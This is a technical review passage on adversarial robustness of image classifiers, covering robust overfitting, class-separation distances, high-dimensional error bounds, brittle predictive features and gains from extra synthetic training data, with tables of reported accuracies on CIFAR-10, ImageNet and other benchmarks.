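More training can widen the gap between training and test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then declined, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which an FGSM-trained network loses its resistance to PGD within an epoch.

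The table gives robust accuracy on test images against PGD, converted from the error rates in the paper. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Images | Norm and budget | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
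| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the stopping point by test accuracy would inflate the result, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% at the best epoch.

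Other common remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights gave a robust accuracy of at most 47.0%. Cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 50.9%. Wider networks also overfitted, but their robust accuracy was higher both at its best and at the end of training.

Early stopping also complicates comparisons between losses, because a new loss can appear to enlarge test margins when the only real difference is that its training stopped at a better time. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES on CIFAR-10 seemed a clear improvement on PGD training. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues obtained 57.7% from plain PGD training by stopping it early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

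### How far apart the classes are

Wide margins on test images would be impossible if images of different classes were nearly identical. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding the closest training image with a different label for each training image and each test image. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distances they found, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

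| Images | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

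If the classes in a dataset are at least 2r apart, some classifier gives every image in it a margin of at least r. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each point to the class of the nearest image. Each image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Changing it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

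This rules out one explanation of small margins on the training images, that images of different classes are too close together for the margins to be larger. We can conclude less from it about new images. The rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, and with a finite training set it just copies the label of the nearest training image. A new photograph of a cat may be far from every dog in the training set and still be closer to one of those dogs than to any cat in the set.

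Yang and colleagues therefore attributed the shortfall to training methods. Some of the networks they tested had outputs that changed too steeply near the images. Others, such as those trained with adversarial training and TRADES, were smoother but had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed the gaps and raised both clean and robust test accuracy.

Half the distance between classes may overstate how large a margin is possible. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest weighted average of images from another class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such L2 distance was 0.578, whereas half the smallest distance between two images of different classes was 1.375. On MNIST the smallest distance to a weighted average was 1.654, which is more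 than half the class separation (1.199), so the weighted averages don't tighten the limit there.

Most of the close averages on CIFAR-10 looked like strongly blurred copies of the original, with no recognisable object. A network with an L2 margin above 0.578 around every training image would have to give at least one of these blurred images the original's label. Kienitz and colleagues argued that training at larger budgets therefore adds label noise, and proposed 0.578 as the largest usable budget.

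That limit comes from the single worst case. Among the 450,000 combinations of a training image and another class, only 132 had an average within 1.375. Adding those 132 blurs to the training set had no measurable effect on test accuracy. Accuracy fell only when the researchers added 26,608 blurs with the original images' labels.

Their extension to the L-infinity norm is also doubtful. They point out that changing 340 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 0.578. But a change of that length produces one of the blurs only if it points in the right direction. In any case, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is below their limit, so ambiguous images cannot explain why ordinary networks fail at that budget.

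### When a tiny error rate forces nearby errors

A nearly perfect classifier can misclassify points close to almost every example, even when the classes are well separated. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each sphere is a class, and its examples are spread evenly over the surface.

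A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors when every step was confined to the sphere, so that each point it reached belonged to the same class. These errors were at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

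Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier has this problem unless its error rate is exactly zero. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10 and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Cutting the errors by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance.

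Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But to cover even 1% of the surface, the cap must reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. In all of them, the measured distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum.

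Yang and colleagues' theorem also applies to the spheres, which are 0.3 apart. A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors and gives every point a margin of 0.15. This is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' bound, which concerns only classifiers that make errors. In 500 dimensions, an error rate above about 0.04% guarantees that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is less than 0.15.

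A perfect classifier can be difficult to reach, and training with cross-entropy loss does not necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared units, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. Training on an unlimited supply of points gave a perfect boundary, but training on a million points gave an ellipsoid with the wrong shape along most of its axes. That network had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. In another run, they started the network from a perfect boundary. Further training lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

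Whether the bound carries over to photographs depends on how the data are spread. The proof assumes that examples vary equally in every direction, but most of the variation in MNIST lies along a few directions. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a set of hypothetical errors that covers 1% of the digits but whose average L2 distance from the digits is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. MNIST's geometry would therefore allow margins about five times as large at a similar error rate, so test error alone does not force margins on MNIST to be small. However, no trained network produced the hypothetical errors.

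### Predictive but fragile patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) proposed that small margins can also come from patterns that are useful on new images. As Kienitz and colleagues summarise this line of work, common image benchmarks contain brittle patterns that predict the label very well, while people usually rely on other patterns. A network that uses the brittle patterns is accurate, but an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

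Suppose an image has two measurable features. The first is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class 90% of the time. The second is +0.05 or −0.05, and its sign always matches the class. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 90% of the time, with an L-infinity margin of 1. A classifier that uses only the second is always right on both training and test images, but its margin is 0.05. If an attack can change each feature by up to 0.1, the first classifier's robust accuracy is 90% and the second's is 0%.

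Training for accuracy favours the second feature, and collecting more examples would not change that. The fragile direction in this account is informative, and giving it up lowers accuracy, whereas in Tanay and Griffin's account overfitting tilts the boundary along directions that carry almost no information about the class.

The frequency experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fit this account. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network appeared to ignore fine detail, and it was also less accurate on unaltered images. Mickisch and colleagues found that margins can be equally small on training and test images. The account explains this too, since a pattern that generalises brings the boundary close to both.

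Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, whereas images of opposite classes in the two-feature example can be only 0.1 apart. A classifier could therefore in principle separate all the CIFAR-10 training images with wide margins, so the data do not necessarily force a network to be fragile. Networks may rely on fragile patterns because these are easier to learn from 50,000 images than the complicated rules that would be both robust and accurate.

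### More images, real and synthetic

If a shortage of examples causes much of the gap, more images should narrow it. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping. They added 500,000 photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled, and the best robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Severe robust overfitting also disappeared, although robust accuracy still varied a lot between epochs.

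Later researchers replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images from generative models, which can produce almost any number of them. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The first number in a wide ResNet's (WRN) name is its depth, and the second is its width. The figure for Carmon and colleagues comes from RobustBench, those for Gowal and Wang from *Auto-ART* (2026), and those for Bartoldson and colleagues from their paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

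| Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021, WRN-70-16 | Synthetic | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023, WRN-70-16 | Synthetic | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, WRN-82-8 | Synthetic | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024, WRN-94-16 | Synthetic | 73.71% |

Network size and training recipes changed along with the data, so the table does not isolate the effect of extra images. The comparison between Wang's network and the WRN-82-8 is more informative, because Bartoldson and colleagues designed the WRN-82-8 to use the same amount of computation in training. It has 79 million parameters, compared with 267 million in Wang's network, and is about a point more robust. They concluded that Wang's network was too large for its training budget. Their largest network trained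 on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Another, trained only on synthetic images, still reached 71.7%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in July 2026 was 75.28%. A WRN-94-16 achieved it with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's features after training. The network's clean accuracy is 93.6%, so AutoAttack turns correct predictions into errors on about 18% of the test images. PGD, a weaker attack, did the same on about 40% of the test images for Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 network. Much of the fragility seen in 2018 was therefore avoidable without changing the test images.

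Robust networks still lose some accuracy on clean images. The leading one is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which has an accuracy of 99.5%. A gap would be expected if robust networks do not use patterns that are useful but fragile, but differences in architecture also contribute. All the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

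On ImageNet, the RobustBench leader is Swin-L, a large transformer network, again with MeanSparse. Its robust accuracy is 62.12% at the smaller budget of 4/255, and its clean accuracy is 78.80%. Of the 30 networks in the ImageNet ranking, 29 used no extra data. AdvXL, by contrast, trains on very large additional datasets. *MIMIR* (2023) lists an AdvXL network with 87 million parameters at 53.0% robust accuracy and 73.4% clean accuracy. The newest network in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024, so more robust networks may now exist for both datasets.
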